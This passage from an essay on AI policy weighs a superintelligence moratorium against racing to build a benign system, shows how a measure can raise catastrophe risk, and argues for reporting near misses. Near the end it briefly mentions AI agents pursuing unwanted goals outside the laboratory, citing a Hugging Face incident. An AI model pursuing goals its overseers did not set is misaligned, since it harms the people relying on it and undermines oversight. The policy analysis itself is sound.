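Even if human extinction is infinitely bad, as some people would say, that doesn't settle which policy to choose. Any probability of extinction above zero would then justify any measure to prevent it, including both stopping all work on superintelligence and hurrying to build a benign one before somebody builds a harmful one, although nobody can do both. In practice, Wenger himself relies on more than a non-zero likelihood to choose between the two. He doubts that countries would coordinate on a moratorium, which affects how much of the risk it would remove, and he dislikes government control over computing, which he counts among a moratorium's drawbacks.

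A measure can also make things worse, in which case *r* is negative. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone builds a disastrous machine, and that a public project to build a benign one would reduce this to 4%. If the project itself had a 2% chance of going disastrously wrong, the total would rise to almost 6%. Nielsen worries that alignment research could backfire in this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor have the same worry about keeping AI in a few hands. For such measures, a higher probability of catastrophe is a reason against acting.

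The test leaves out who pays and who bears the risk, and it treats a very uncertain probability as if it were known. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to base policy on. That is a serious problem for the halt, because its break-even point lies within the range of the tournament estimates. It matters much less for reporting near misses, which passes the test across that whole range if the loss is as large as the tournaments assumed. Reports could also narrow the range. The case for a halt would be much weaker if five years of reports showed that agents hardly ever pursue unwanted goals outside the laboratory, and much stronger if they showed an incident like the Hugging Face one every month.
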